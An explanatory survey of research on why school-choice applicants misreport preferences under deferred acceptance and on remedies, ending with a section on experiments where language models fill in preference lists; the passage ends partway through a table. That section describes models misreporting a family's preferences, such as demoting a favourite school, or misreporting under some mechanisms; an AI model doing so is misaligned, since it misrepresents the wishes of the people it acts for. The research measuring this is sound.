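Under deferred acceptance (DA), an applicant ranks schools, and their true ranking is always a best report. Many people still submit a different ranking, both in the laboratory and in real admissions. Rees-Jones and Shorrer sort the explanations from behavioral economics into three families: applicants may misread the incentives, care about more than which school they get, or misjudge their chances. Applicants may also skip schools they are sure they can't get into, or distrust whoever runs the match.

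Nearly all of these explanations predict that people will avoid asking for places they are unlikely to get, so the explanations are hard to tell apart. Researchers have found only a few situations in which the predictions differ.

### Misreading the incentives

Few parents could be expected to work out on their own that DA is strategyproof. The first proofs appeared in mathematics and operations research journals, and Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that doctoral students still work through them as an exercise.

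It is hard to see that the truth is the best report partly because the argument goes case by case. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) describes a strategyproof mechanism as one that gives each applicant the school she ranks highest among those that would take her. Her own list does not affect which schools would take her. Suppose she prefers A, then B, then C, and is certain of a place at C.

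| Schools that would take her | Result of listing A, B, C | Result of listing B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | C |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| A, B and C | A | B |

The true list is at least as good as the false one in every row and better in the last. But someone who looks at each list as a whole, instead of comparing them row by row, sees that the true list could leave her at C and the false list could get her B, so neither is obviously better. Economists call this mistake a failure of contingent reasoning.

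If this is the problem, people should do better under a procedure that spares them the reasoning, such as choosing in turn from the places still open. Shengwu Li found that they did in his experiment with four cash prizes. But Meisner and von Wangenheim point out that people who want to avoid disappointment would also do better under this procedure, because someone who can see which prizes are left doesn't risk hoping for one they can't get.

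Other applicants may avoid long shots because doing so works elsewhere. In job markets, dating and immediate acceptance (IA), people can lose a good option by chasing a long shot. An applicant might confuse DA with IA, much as some of Cason and Plott's subjects apparently confused an unfamiliar pricing task with an ordinary sale. Or she might never study the rules and do what has worked before. Rees-Jones and Shorrer find this explanation very natural, but in 2023 they knew of no study whose main aim was to test it.

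There is some indirect evidence that people may misreport because they think others do. Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov told subjects in a top trading cycles experiment that other participants were misreporting. Truth-telling fell, although the truth was still each subject's best report whatever the others did.

In *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019) raise two objections to the idea that applicants misreport because they think ranking a program higher improves their chances of getting in. First, that belief gives an applicant a reason to move a program that is easy to get into up her list, but no reason to leave the scholarship version of a program off it. Second, where programs admit everyone above a cutoff score, she would have to believe that ranking a program higher lowers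 its cutoff. These objections are strong if applicants have a worked-out but false theory of deferred acceptance, and weaker if they follow a habit without ever having thought about what it implies.

An applicant can also understand the order in which DA considers her choices and still undervalue the later ones. Suppose she has a 20% chance at A, which is worth 100 to her, and a 90% chance at B, which is worth 60, and that the two decisions are independent. If she fills in the first line as though it were her only choice, she values A at 20 and B at 54, so she puts B first. But a rejection from A would still leave her a 90% chance at B. Listing A first is therefore worth 63.2 on average, compared with 56 for listing B first.

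Wang and colleagues, whose work Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe, proposed this explanation after studying college applicants in Ningxia, China, who could list only a limited number of colleges under DA. The most common first choice was a college where admission was nearly certain, and most students ranked some less selective college above a more selective one. Either pattern could reflect real tastes, but a survey experiment also supported the explanation. Wang and colleagues estimate that this kind of short-sightedness describes about half of the students better than full rationality does.

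### Avoiding disappointment

An applicant may understand DA perfectly and still prefer to submit a false list, if the list affects how she will feel about the result. Dreyfuss and colleagues, like Meisner and von Wangenheim, use a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which people compare what they get with what they expected, and falling short hurts more than exceeding the expectation by the same amount pleases. An applicant who lists a popular school gives herself some hope of getting in, so missing out hurts more than if she had not listed it.

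Suppose an applicant is guaranteed a place at B, which is worth 60 to her. She has a 10% chance at A, which is worth 100. Gains count at face value for her, and losses count three times as much. If she lists A first:

- The school itself is worth 64 on average (10% of 100 plus 90% of 60).
- If she gets A, she compares it with the 90% chance of B that she expected, and feels a gain of 36 (90% of the difference of 40). This happens 10% of the time, so it adds 3.6.
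- If she gets B, she compares it with the 10% chance of A, and feels a loss of 4, which counts as 12. This happens 90% of the time, so it takes away 10.8.

The total is 56.8. If she leaves A off the list, she is certain to get B and feels no gain or loss, so the total is 60. She therefore does best to leave off A, even though it is the better school. Ranking A below B would have the same effect, because B is certain to take her.

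More generally, let p be the chance at A, d the difference in value between the schools, and λ the weight of losses relative to gains. Compared with leaving A off, listing it first adds

pd[1 − (λ − 1)(1 − p)]

The table's first column gives p, and the other columns give the value of listing A first. Leaving A off is worth 60 in every case.

| Chance at A | No loss aversion (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
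|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 80% | 92 | 85.6 | 79.2 |

The applicant leaves A off her list only if her chances are poor and λ is above 2. The size of d doesn't matter, so in this model she would leave A off even if it were far better than B. Dreyfuss and colleagues get a more plausible answer by counting gains and losses separately for each school, so that someone who gets A also feels the loss of B. In their version, an applicant with a guaranteed place at B, an even chance at A and a λ of 3 puts B first only if A is worth less than three times as much to her as B.

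Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a review of more than 150 articles in which the average estimate of λ was between 1.8 and 2.1, and 38% of estimates were above 2. Under their model, many people are therefore not loss averse enough to misreport for this reason, however poor their chances.

The model also restricts which false lists a loss-averse applicant would submit. If she puts her favorite school first, she ranks the rest truthfully. If she puts another school first, she ranks the schools she likes better than that one in reverse order, with her favorite last among them, and keeps the remaining schools in their true order. With four schools, only 8 of the 24 possible orders fit this description, including the true one.

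Meisner and von Wangenheim checked this against Li's experiment, in which 29% of lists were false. More than half of the false lists fit the pattern, compared with the 30% expected if people picked false lists at random. Of the participants with the lowest priority score, 18% reversed the order completely, while none with the highest score did.

Dreyfuss and colleagues estimated λ at 2.0 from the same data. They compared this with a model in which people aren't loss averse but make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are more costly. The participants' choices were more than ten million times as likely under the loss aversion model as under the random mistakes model.

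This is good evidence against purely random mistakes but weaker evidence against a habit carried over from IA, because in Li's experiment the most valuable prizes were also the hardest to get. Someone who listed the easy prizes first could have been keeping her hopes low to avoid disappointment or, as under IA, trying not to miss out on those prizes. However, Dreyfuss and colleagues report further evidence that Li's participants had not confused the procedure with IA.

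Experimenters in Aachen ran a cleaner test online in 2021. They had 421 people, mostly students, rank two jobs that paid €10 and €4. Everyone was certain to get one of the jobs, so ranking the better one first could not leave anyone with nothing. The ranking mattered only if both jobs were open, which had a 10% chance in both versions of the test. The chance that only the better job would be open was 40% in one version and 5% in the other. If loss aversion drives the rankings, people who weigh losses at least 2.25 times as much as gains should rank the worse job first in the 5% version, and almost nobody should in the 40% version.

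In the first version, 3.8% of people ranked the worse job first, and in the second, 7.5% did. The difference could plausibly be due to chance, and it is small compared with the misreporting rates in most school-choice experiments. This suggests that loss aversion explains only a small part of misreporting in the laboratory. But an applicant who has spent months hoping for a particular school may have more disappointment to fear than someone who misses out on €6.

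### Disliking rejection

People may also want to get whatever they listed first. Meisner (2021), in *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness*, models applicants who enjoy getting their listed first choice and dislike being turned down by the schools above the one they get. Suppose the applicant with a guaranteed place at B has no loss aversion, but getting her listed first choice adds 5 points and getting her listed second choice subtracts 5. With a 10% chance at A, listing A first is worth 60 on average (64 for the school, minus 4 for its place on her list), while listing B first is worth 65.

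Now suppose she has no chance at A. A loss-averse applicant would be indifferent between the two orders, because both give her B for certain and neither raises her hopes. An applicant who dislikes rejection even mildly would still put B first. Meisner points to this difference as a way to tell the two explanations apart.

He also proves that any order can be the best one to submit, given some beliefs about admission. So researchers can't use a strange list to refute the model unless they also know what the applicant thought her chances were. Reporting truthfully is guaranteed to be best, however strong these feelings are, only if better schools are no harder to get into.

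Rees-Jones and Shorrer cite an experiment by the economists Kloosterman and Troyan that supports this kind of model. They also mention that people regularly advise medical students to say they matched with their first choice, whether or not they did. A student who ranks an attainable program first, and matches there, can say this honestly.

Dreyfuss and colleagues doubt that people misreport to protect their self-image where programs publish cutoff scores, since applicants there learn which programs would have rejected them whatever they listed. But those applicants can still enjoy saying they got their first choice. A dislike of rejection could also have produced the small difference between the versions of the Aachen experiment, but that experiment is less informative about self-image because chance alone decided which jobs were open, so nobody had to take a rejection personally.

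### Misjudging the chances

An applicant who ranks every acceptable school in true order doesn't need to know her chances of admission. False beliefs about those chances can hurt her only if she leaves schools out, either because the list length is capped or because she thinks listing them is pointless. So false beliefs alone can't explain why someone would rank a school she might get into below one she likes less.

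Overconfidence covers several kinds of false belief, with different effects. People who think they stand higher in the priority order than they do will list too few safe schools. In Chile's school match, which uses DA, Arteaga and colleagues found that about 20% of applicants submitted lists that left them with more than a 30% chance of getting no place. Surveys suggested that applicants overestimated their chances. Most misreports under strategyproof mechanisms, however, are too modest, and the overconfident medical students in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's task misreported less than others. A different form of overconfidence, too much certainty about one's own forecasts, fits the modest lists better, because it would lead an applicant to assume that a school will reject her when it is only unlikely to admit her.

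People also tend to overlook that schools often judge them on the same evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (2024), Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman study how this affects students' lists when they can list only a limited number of schools. Rees-Jones and Shorrer give an example from an earlier version of that work. A student values school A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1, and can list only two. She doesn't yet know her test score, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. A requires a score of at least 50, B requires at least 45, and C admits everyone.

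If A rejects her, her score is below 50, so she has only a 10% chance of reaching B's cutoff. But if she treats the two decisions as unrelated, she still thinks her chance at B is 55%.

| List | Average value | Average value as she sees it | Chance of no place | Chance of no place as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.6 | 2.05 | 45% | 22.5% |
| A, C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

A student who lists schools A and B ends up with no place nearly half the time. The mistake should be common where a single score decides admission to every school, and harmless where each school runs its own lottery. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that laboratory experiments support a role for this error. In countries including Ghana and Kenya, where students apply before they know their scores, some list a second choice with a higher cutoff than their first. If the first school rejects them, the second is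 certain to reject them too.

These lists can rank schools in people's true order of preference, so correlation neglect explains why people choose the wrong schools when the length of the list is capped, but not why they misorder them.

### Skipping schools and distrusting the system

If applicants skipped only schools where they had little or no chance, misreports would almost never leave anyone worse off. Much of the evidence from admissions fits this explanation. Tomás Larroucau and Ignacio Rios studied the Chilean college match, in which about 90% of applicants had room for more programs on their lists. Only 43% of them put first the program they said they would choose if they could get in anywhere, and they tended to leave out programs where their chances were low. But skipping such programs can't explain why some Hungarian applicants gave up tuition waivers they would have won, unless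 they also misjudged their chances. Nor can it explain the misreports in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's task, where the medical students had some chance at every program.

Distrust leads some parents to shorten their lists. Gross and colleagues interviewed parents in Denver and New Orleans, where the school systems used strategyproof procedures with a cap on list length. Parents had heard that they should fill in every line, but few could reconcile this advice with how they thought the system worked. Some believed that listing a less popular school, even in fourth or fifth place, would reveal that they were willing to accept it, and that their child would then be sent there to fill a seat, so they listed only one or two schools.

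Someone with this suspicion has a reason to submit a short list but no reason to rank a safe school above her favorite. Distrust can explain short lists better than lists in a false order, and it explains little in the residency match, where almost all the students trusted the organizers to run the algorithm honestly. Distrust is not always foolish, since early claims that the residency match was strategyproof for applicants were wrong.

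### What ability and competition reveal

In a 2017 review, Hassidim and colleagues found that misreporting was repeatedly associated with lower cognitive ability and with expecting stronger competition.

The link with competition is the firmer of the two, because worse chances themselves led to more misreporting in Li's experiment, the medical students' task and the Hungarian waiver cuts. But this doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because people with poor chances have more disappointment and rejection to avoid, they lose less by skipping a school, and a habit learned under IA would lead them to play safe. Even random mistakes should be more common when they do less harm.

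Meisner and von Wangenheim note that in experiments the same person may report truthfully with one priority score and falsely with another, so misreporting isn't just a fixed trait of people who don't understand DA. A full explanation has to account for why this misunderstanding leads people to misreport when their chances are poor.

If less able people misreport more often, that would be evidence for misunderstanding over aversion to disappointment, since there is no obvious reason for able people to mind disappointment less. In real admissions, however, less able applicants also have worse odds of getting in, so the two effects are hard to separate.

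In a laboratory experiment, Christian Basteck and Marco Mantovani (2018) found that participants of lower cognitive ability were more likely than others to end up at poor schools under IA, and that the gap was smaller under DA. This supports the idea that strategyproof mechanisms protect people who reason less well, but it doesn't show whether participants reported truthfully.

Experiments that measured truthfulness have found conflicting results on reasoning ability. The medical students who did better on a reasoning test were more truthful, but in the experiment by Freer and colleagues, people who did better were less truthful. Both results could be right, because it takes some thought to come up with a strategy and more to see that it is useless. People who get only as far as the strategy might misreport more than people who simply copy the payment table. Nobody seems to have tested this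 directly. For now, the results on ability are weak evidence for any one explanation of misreporting.

### Errors and deliberate choices

A misreport can be considered an error if the applicant would change her list once she understood the rules and knew her chances. By this test, an applicant makes an error if she confuses DA with IA or thinks only about which school to rank first. She also makes one if she misjudges her chances or wrongly suspects the school system of using her list against her, even though her list made sense given what she believed. Skipping a school that would certainly reject her is not an error.

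People who dread disappointment or rejection would keep their lists. Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that "misrepresentation" may be the wrong word for this. Such an applicant would still choose A if both schools offered her a place, so her list misstates which school she prefers, but it accurately reflects what she wants from the application as a whole. Some Israeli psychology applicants confirmed their lists despite the on-screen warning. They may have understood their choice or been confident in a mistake.

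Dreyfuss and colleagues add that a deliberate choice can still be a mistake of another kind, if loss aversion conflicts with what people really want. For example, the disappointment of a rejection might last a few weeks, while the applicant will spend years at whichever school they attend.

Deliberate misreports also affect other people. Meisner and von Wangenheim show that when students differ in loss aversion or confidence, some with high priority will not apply to the most sought-after schools, and lower-priority students who are less loss-averse or more confident will get those seats instead. A strategyproof mechanism could therefore favor the children who mind disappointment least, even if the district explained it perfectly to every family.

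## Attempts to reduce misreporting

Many people who misreport under a strategyproof mechanism seem not to realize that reporting truthfully is their best strategy. Organizers can respond by changing how people report, explaining the rules better, telling people what to do, or giving them better information about their chances. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly in laboratories, where they can run the same market with and without the change.

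### Choosing in turn instead of submitting a list

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defined a stricter property than strategyproofness. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has a strategy that passes the following test. Take any other strategy and find the point where the two first call for different actions. From there on,

worst possible result of the recommended strategy ≥ best possible result of the other strategy

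where each side allows for anything the other participants might do.

Suppose three students compete for one seat at each of three schools, A, B and C, in a random serial dictatorship, and one student prefers A, then B, then C. If the students submit lists, her true list could leave her at C, while the false list B, A, C could get her B, so the true list fails the test for obvious dominance. If the students instead choose in turn, she might find B and C still open. She is then certain to get whichever she picks, so the truthful choice, B, passes. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* explains that this works because each person moves only once and picks from a set that no later move can change.

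The test is based on someone who knows what each choice could lead to but fails at contingent reasoning. Li gives the example of a player who prefers A, B, C and D in that order. Moving left leads to A or C, and moving right leads to B or D, depending on the other player's move. Left is always better if it leads to A when right would lead to B, and to C when right would lead to D. But if left leads to C when right would lead to B, left isn't always better. A player who sees only the possible results can't tell these two games apart. Li proves that a strategy passes the test exactly when such a player can recognize it as best.

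Choosing in turn also requires less trust. Someone who picks a place and receives it can see that the organizer kept the promise, whereas an applicant who submits a list has to believe that the organizer processes it as announced. Li shows more generally that if an organizer can produce a set of outcomes using only promises whose violation each participant could detect on their own, then an obviously strategyproof mechanism can produce the same outcomes.

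Other economists used the false lists from Li's experiment with four cash prizes to study loss aversion. The experiment also included groups that took turns picking a prize instead of submitting lists. Eighteen groups of four played each version for ten rounds, without advice on how to play. Li later ran a single round with new subjects and prizes twelve times as large, worth up to $15. The table shows the share of games in which the outcome differed from that of truthful play.

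| | Submitting lists | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 29% | 7% |
| Single round, larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

Over all ten rounds, the shares were 36% and 7%. Practice may have helped the groups that submitted lists, but their improvement could also be due to chance. Larger prizes made no clear difference.

These figures are shares of games, not of people. In the ten-round version, each game had four lists, and 29% of all lists were false. If the false lists had been spread independently across games, about three-quarters of the games would have contained at least one. Many of the false lists must therefore have had no effect.

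Few school systems could use an obviously strategyproof mechanism. Li proves that no such mechanism can reproduce top trading cycles with three or more participants if their preferences are unrestricted. The economists Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved a similar result for deferred acceptance when schools may have any priorities. An obviously strategyproof problem can also be hard. Li points out that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz is obviously strategyproof, since every question has one right answer whatever anyone else does.

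### What makes the simpler formats work

People who choose in turn also answer smaller questions and see more of what is happening, so obvious strategyproofness may not be the main reason they do better. Researchers can use auctions to separate these effects. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it is best for bidders to bid what the object is worth to them. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The two auctions should produce the same result, but only the clock auction is obviously strategyproof. In Li's experiment, the final price was within $2 of the truthful price 31 percentage points more often in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction.

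*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) discusses a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that changed a sealed-bid auction into an ascending clock auction in steps. In one version, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run through the prices to find the winner. This version is not obviously strategyproof, yet it removed about half of the difference in untruthful bidding between the two auctions. Letting subjects bid while the clock ran, which makes the auction obviously strategyproof, accounted for only another 12%, and that could be due to chance. Showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%, even though this information does not affect the best bid.

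Zhang thinks the clock helps because it leads people to compare each bid with the next one up. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out that people simply learned from the results of their own bids. Either way, most of the clock's benefit seems to come from something other than the property Li defined.

Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, offer another explanation, which is that people find it easier to pick one thing from a menu than to rank everything. In their mechanisms a participant picks an object and may lose it later, in which case she picks again from a smaller menu. Bó and Hakimov compared this format with lists and with obviously strategyproof versions. For TTC, an obviously strategyproof version exists only under certain priorities, which economists call acyclic. Zhang gives these truth-telling rates from the published version of the experiment:

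| Rule | Lists | Picking from menus | Obviously strategyproof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| TTC, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| TTC, other priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |

Picking from menus clearly increased truth-telling under TTC but not under serial dictatorship. Participants who picked from menus still got better objects under serial dictatorship than those who submitted lists. The obviously strategyproof versions had the highest truth-telling rates, but participants in them got no better objects than those who picked from menus. Bó and Hakimov explain that the remaining mistakes in the obviously strategyproof versions were more likely to leave participants with a worse object.

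The 77% for TTC also combines two kinds of decision with very different results. In the obviously strategyproof version, a participant can take an object for good or pass and wait for something better. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when the best move was to take their favorite object on offer, but only 56% of the time when it was to pass, even though passing was the best move by the same standard of obviousness. People seem to do much better when they can pick what they want and keep it than when they have to foresee what will come later.

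Adding steps to a procedure can also give participants more chances to make mistakes. Zhang describes a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez on dividing a fixed quantity among people who each want a particular amount. In their obviously strategyproof procedure, participants decided one unit at a time whether to stop or continue. Participants more often made the choices a best strategy required, but the procedure produced the intended division no more often than simply asking people how much they wanted. Brown and colleagues attribute this to small mistakes that added up over several decisions.

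### Deferred acceptance one application at a time

Deferred acceptance (DA) is a series of applications and rejections, so organizers can let students apply themselves instead of having a computer apply for them. Each student applies to one school, learns whether the school is holding or rejecting the application, and applies to another school after a rejection.

In theory, students have less incentive to be truthful when they apply step by step than when they submit lists, which fix their later applications in advance. Students applying step by step can react to what they see, so a truthful application could lead others to respond in a way that leaves the applicant worse off. Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) show in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* that applying in true order is not always best under the step-by-step process, although it still is if everyone else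 follows some fixed list.

In Bó and Hakimov (2020), *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, groups of eight students competed for places at eight universities over 20 rounds, with new preferences and priorities each round. Subjects who applied step by step followed their true preferences significantly more often than those who submitted ranked lists. The results were also more often stable, meaning that no seat a student wanted stayed empty or went to someone with lower priority. The gain in stability matters because truth-telling rates are hard to compare across the two formats. A student whose first application succeeds makes only one choice, and so has fewer chances to make a visible mistake than someone who ranks eight universities.

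In both formats, subjects who misreported typically skipped universities that they expected to reject them. Bó and Hakimov think that applying step by step helps because it shows people when this strategy fails. A student who skips her favorite for a safer university and is then rejected by the safer one learns at once that her forecast was wrong, while with lists she sees only the final result. This explanation also fits the auction experiment, where bidders did better when they could see rivals dropping out.

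Klijn and colleagues found a smaller effect in markets with four students and four schools. Students applied to schools in their true order of preference only slightly more often than they ranked them in that order on a list, and stability improved in only some of the four markets. Their subjects knew everyone's preferences and priorities, while Bó and Hakimov's were uncertain about priorities. Smaller markets also leave less room for improvement, because people make fewer mistakes on short lists.

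In Klijn and colleagues' experiment, a manipulable mechanism produced the best results. When schools made offers one at a time and students decided which to hold, 90% of outcomes were stable, compared with 64% when students submitted lists to ordinary DA. Reacting to a real offer may be easier than planning for every possible one. But in an experiment by Echenique, Wilson and Yariv, with people on both sides of a step-by-step market, proposers often skipped partners they preferred, and only about 48% of outcomes were stable.

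Running a match this way takes time. In the French college admissions system, which has made offers in stages since 2018, students get between one and five days to answer each offer. But a student facing thousands of programs may need to apply to only a few, rather than rank them all as a full list would require.

### Explaining why the truth is safe

Changing the explanation is easier than changing the format. The usual explanation of DA describes the rounds of applications and rejections, while a menu description starts from the result. It could read: "Other students' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools would take you. Your own list can't change that. Of those schools, you will get the one you ranked highest." Economists who have worked on such descriptions include Katuščák and Kittsteiner, in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, and Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas.

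The experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, which Zhang summarizes, had mixed results in two mechanisms simpler than DA. The first was median voting, where the middle vote wins. If four other people vote for tax rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, a fifth voter can get any rate from 20% to 40% by voting for it, and a vote outside that range produces the nearer end of it. Describing the mechanism to subjects in terms of this range increased truthful voting. The second was a second-price auction with five bidders. Subjects read that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. This description did not change how they bid.

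Zhang suggests that the description failed in the auction because bidders still had to name a single number without knowing the price, and nothing led them to compare bids. But the description helped voters, who also don't know the available range when they vote, so the difference between the two results remains unexplained.

Zhang's theory implies another explanation that organizers could give applicants. Under DA, TTC or serial dictatorship, swapping two neighboring schools on a list and leaving the rest unchanged can change an applicant's result only from one of those two schools to the other. She therefore only has to decide which of the two she prefers. Suppose her true order is A, B, C and she has written C, A, B. Swapping C and A gives A, C, B, and then swapping C and B gives A, B, C. Neither swap can hurt her, so the true list is at least as good as her original one. This argument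 avoids the many cases that make strategyproofness hard to see, but none of the experiments that Zhang collects tested it as a written explanation.

Knowing more about the procedure does not necessarily make people more truthful. In a field experiment with top trading cycles (TTC), Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov found that truth-telling rose when people read that the mechanism was strategyproof and fell when they read how it worked. Subjects also reported their beliefs less truthfully when they saw the details of the payment rule for those reports. People can use a description of the steps to invent strategies, without necessarily seeing why those strategies fail.

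### Following advice

Organizers can also tell people what to do without explaining the mechanism. *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) compared three groups of subjects under DA. One group read only the rules, another read only that strategic ranking would never help them, and a third read both. Truth-telling was much more common in both groups that got the advice, with no significant difference between them. About 30% of matchings were stable with the rules alone, compared with 100% with the advice alone and 87.5% with both.

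The people who got only the advice did not know the rules, so they could hardly have worked out why the advice was right. They must have trusted it. An experiment with TTC by Guillen and Alexander Hing also suggests that people trust advice without checking it. Subjects were more truthful when given correct advice and less truthful when given wrong advice. If they had checked the advice against the rules, the wrong advice should have had little effect.

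People don't follow all advice, however. Hermstrüwer also advised subjects under immediate acceptance (IA), where some did best by ranking a less preferred school first and others by ranking one second. Subjects became less truthful after reading which false list would serve them best, but they were no more likely to submit that list. Advice to be truthful may be easier to follow because people only have to write down what they want.

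Under DA, an applicant who follows correct advice does as well as one who understands the mechanism. But following advice doesn't protect applicants if a friend or a paid consultant gives them different advice, or if an organizer wrongly claims that a mechanism is strategyproof, as happened in the early residency match. Hermstrüwer notes that in many countries companies sell admissions strategies to families, and these companies benefit if the procedure stays obscure.

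Advice from earlier participants could spread good strategies or bad ones. According to Hermstrüwer, experiments by Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter found that conversations among subjects and advice from one generation of subjects to the next improved strategies and stability under both DA and IA. Real families, however, may get advice from people who learned under a different mechanism. The Boston parents' group, for example, taught strategies that made sense under IA but would be pointless under DA.

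Official advice varies in how much it explains. In 2019, officials running the school lottery in Washington, D.C. told families to rank schools in the order they liked them, called the system strategyproof and mentioned that it rested on Nobel Prize-winning work. Chicago told families to list programs in order of choice and added that this was "the order in which the student will be considered." That would also be true under IA, so it gives a suspicious parent no reason to believe an ambitious first choice is safe. Hermstrüwer adds that many districts that give such advice don't make it easy to find.

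Even prominent advice has worked less well in real admissions than in Hermstrüwer's laboratory. Many of the Israeli psychology applicants passed up a chance of funding despite repeated advice to be truthful. Laboratory subjects read the advice shortly before acting on it and hear nothing that contradicts it, whereas applicants spend months forming hopes and hearing rumors.

There is little evidence on how long any of these effects last. In Li's experiment, people who chose in turn still did better after five rounds of practice, but they were using the simpler format throughout. A better test is whether people stay truthful once they return to the harder format. Zhang cites an auction experiment by Ronald Harstad in which subjects who had bid in a clock auction later did somewhat better with sealed bids. Harstad thinks they had mostly learned that overbidding loses money. School applicants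 get much less practice, and they can't tell from a rejection what a different list would have gotten them.

### Telling applicants their chances

Information about the competition can make people more or less truthful, depending on when they get it. In many school-choice experiments, subjects were less truthful when they knew more about how popular each school was. In one version of Bó and Hakimov's step-by-step procedure, universities announced the lowest grade among the students they were holding after each round. Subjects were slightly but significantly more truthful with this information than when they applied step by step without it. The difference came from people who had been rejected and could then see which universities were still open to them. Almost all of them applied to their favorite among those, since they had little need to guess about their options.

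School systems in Chile and New Haven have also tried warning families whose lists leave a high risk of getting no place. Suppose a student lists two schools that would admit her with chances of 40% and 50%, independently of each other. She has a 30% chance of getting no place (0.6 × 0.5). If a warning leads her to add a third school with an independent 80% chance, the risk falls to 6%. Under deferred acceptance (DA), adding a school at the bottom of the list doesn't reduce her chances at the schools above it.

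Such a warning corrects a different mistake than advice and menu descriptions do. It can help someone who has listed too few schools, but it gives no reason to rank them truthfully and could even make the order worse. A parent who reads that a list is risky may move a safe school to the top or drop the favorite, and under DA neither change lowers the risk of getting no place. A warning under DA should therefore tell families to add schools below the ones they have listed, without changing the existing order.

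Under IA, a warning must also account for how a school's position on the applicant's list affects admission, which most parents in New Haven misunderstood.

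## Language models that report preferences for people

People could avoid some of these mistakes by letting a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fill in the list for them. A model can make two kinds of error. It can identify a family's preferences correctly but misreport them, for example by moving the family's favorite school down the list because the family seems unlikely to get a place there. It can also misidentify the preferences and report the wrong ones faithfully, for example by ranking schools by test scores for a family that cares most about a short journey.

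Experiments with matching mechanisms and auctions usually give the model a fully specified set of preferences and check whether it reports them. They can therefore detect misreporting, but they don't test whether the model would misunderstand what a person wants.

### Matching markets run by language models

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, simulated markets in which five applicants competed for five places. In each market, a single model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, made all the decisions. Each applicant's prompt contained the rules, the applicant's true preferences, and everyone else's preferences and priorities. It also included an instruction to get a place as high as possible on the applicant's true list. The prompts did not name the mechanism or mention that truthful reporting might be a best strategy.

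Hoshino and colleagues used five sets of preferences and priorities, and described each one in three ways, as a job market, as high school admissions and as nursery admissions. They ran every combination 100 times. They took three of the five sets, and the instructions for deferred acceptance (DA) and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), from the experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, so they could compare the models with people.

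| Mechanism | Strategyproof | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% |
| DA | yes | 95% |
| Top trading cycles (TTC) | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| EADA, compulsory version | no | 87% |
| Immediate acceptance (IA) | no | by far the lowest |

The models' truth-telling rates for DA and EADA are averages over the two markets that Hoshino and colleagues compared with the human experiment. They put people's rates in that experiment at about 55% under DA and 70% under EADA, so the models were more truthful than people under both mechanisms. The models were also more truthful under DA than under EADA, as theory predicts, while people were more truthful under EADA.

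When the models misreported under IA, they often got a better place than they would have if all reports had been truthful. Under EADA, a well-chosen misreport could also lead to a better place in the same two markets, but the models' misreports often left them worse off. Gemini made many misreports under TTC, where no misreport can lead to a better place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the misreports under these more complicated rules came from misunderstanding the rules or from too much reasoning about strategy.

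The misreports also affected the market as a whole. In three of the five markets, truthful lists would have produced a Pareto efficient outcome under DA, EADA and TTC. In two of those three, the models reached such an outcome less often under EADA and TTC than under DA, apparently because more of them misreported. Under DA, at least 86% of outcomes were stable in every condition.

These results may not carry over to a real school district. Some models named the mechanism or mentioned dominant strategies unprompted in their written reasoning, so they may have recognized a textbook problem. They might not recognize a local procedure with sibling rules, a lottery and a cap on list length. Truth-telling was also about 4 percentage points lower on average when the prompt described a job market rather than schools or nurseries, even though the rules were the same. GPT-5.2 accounted for most of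 the difference.

The 100 runs of each combination show how consistently a model responds to one prompt, but they cover only five markets. GPT-5.2 ran with its optional reasoning turned off, and both models are older than the strongest ones available in October 2026. The published sample prompt for DA also contains the rules of EADA. This is probably an error in the appendix, since the models behaved differently under the two mechanisms, but it means that readers can't check what instructions the models received under DA.

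### How the prompt changes the report

A short addition to the prompt can make a model much more or less truthful. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these older models because newer ones make too few mistakes to study. In one experiment, the models played four students competing for one seat at each of four schools under DA. Each student knew its true preferences, its priority at each school and which schools were generally popular.

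Zhu and colleagues measured the share of pairs of schools that a list put in the wrong order, averaged over the four models.

| Addition to the rules of DA | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| An outline of what follows each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| A statement that rejections do no harm | 0.2% |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | about 19% |

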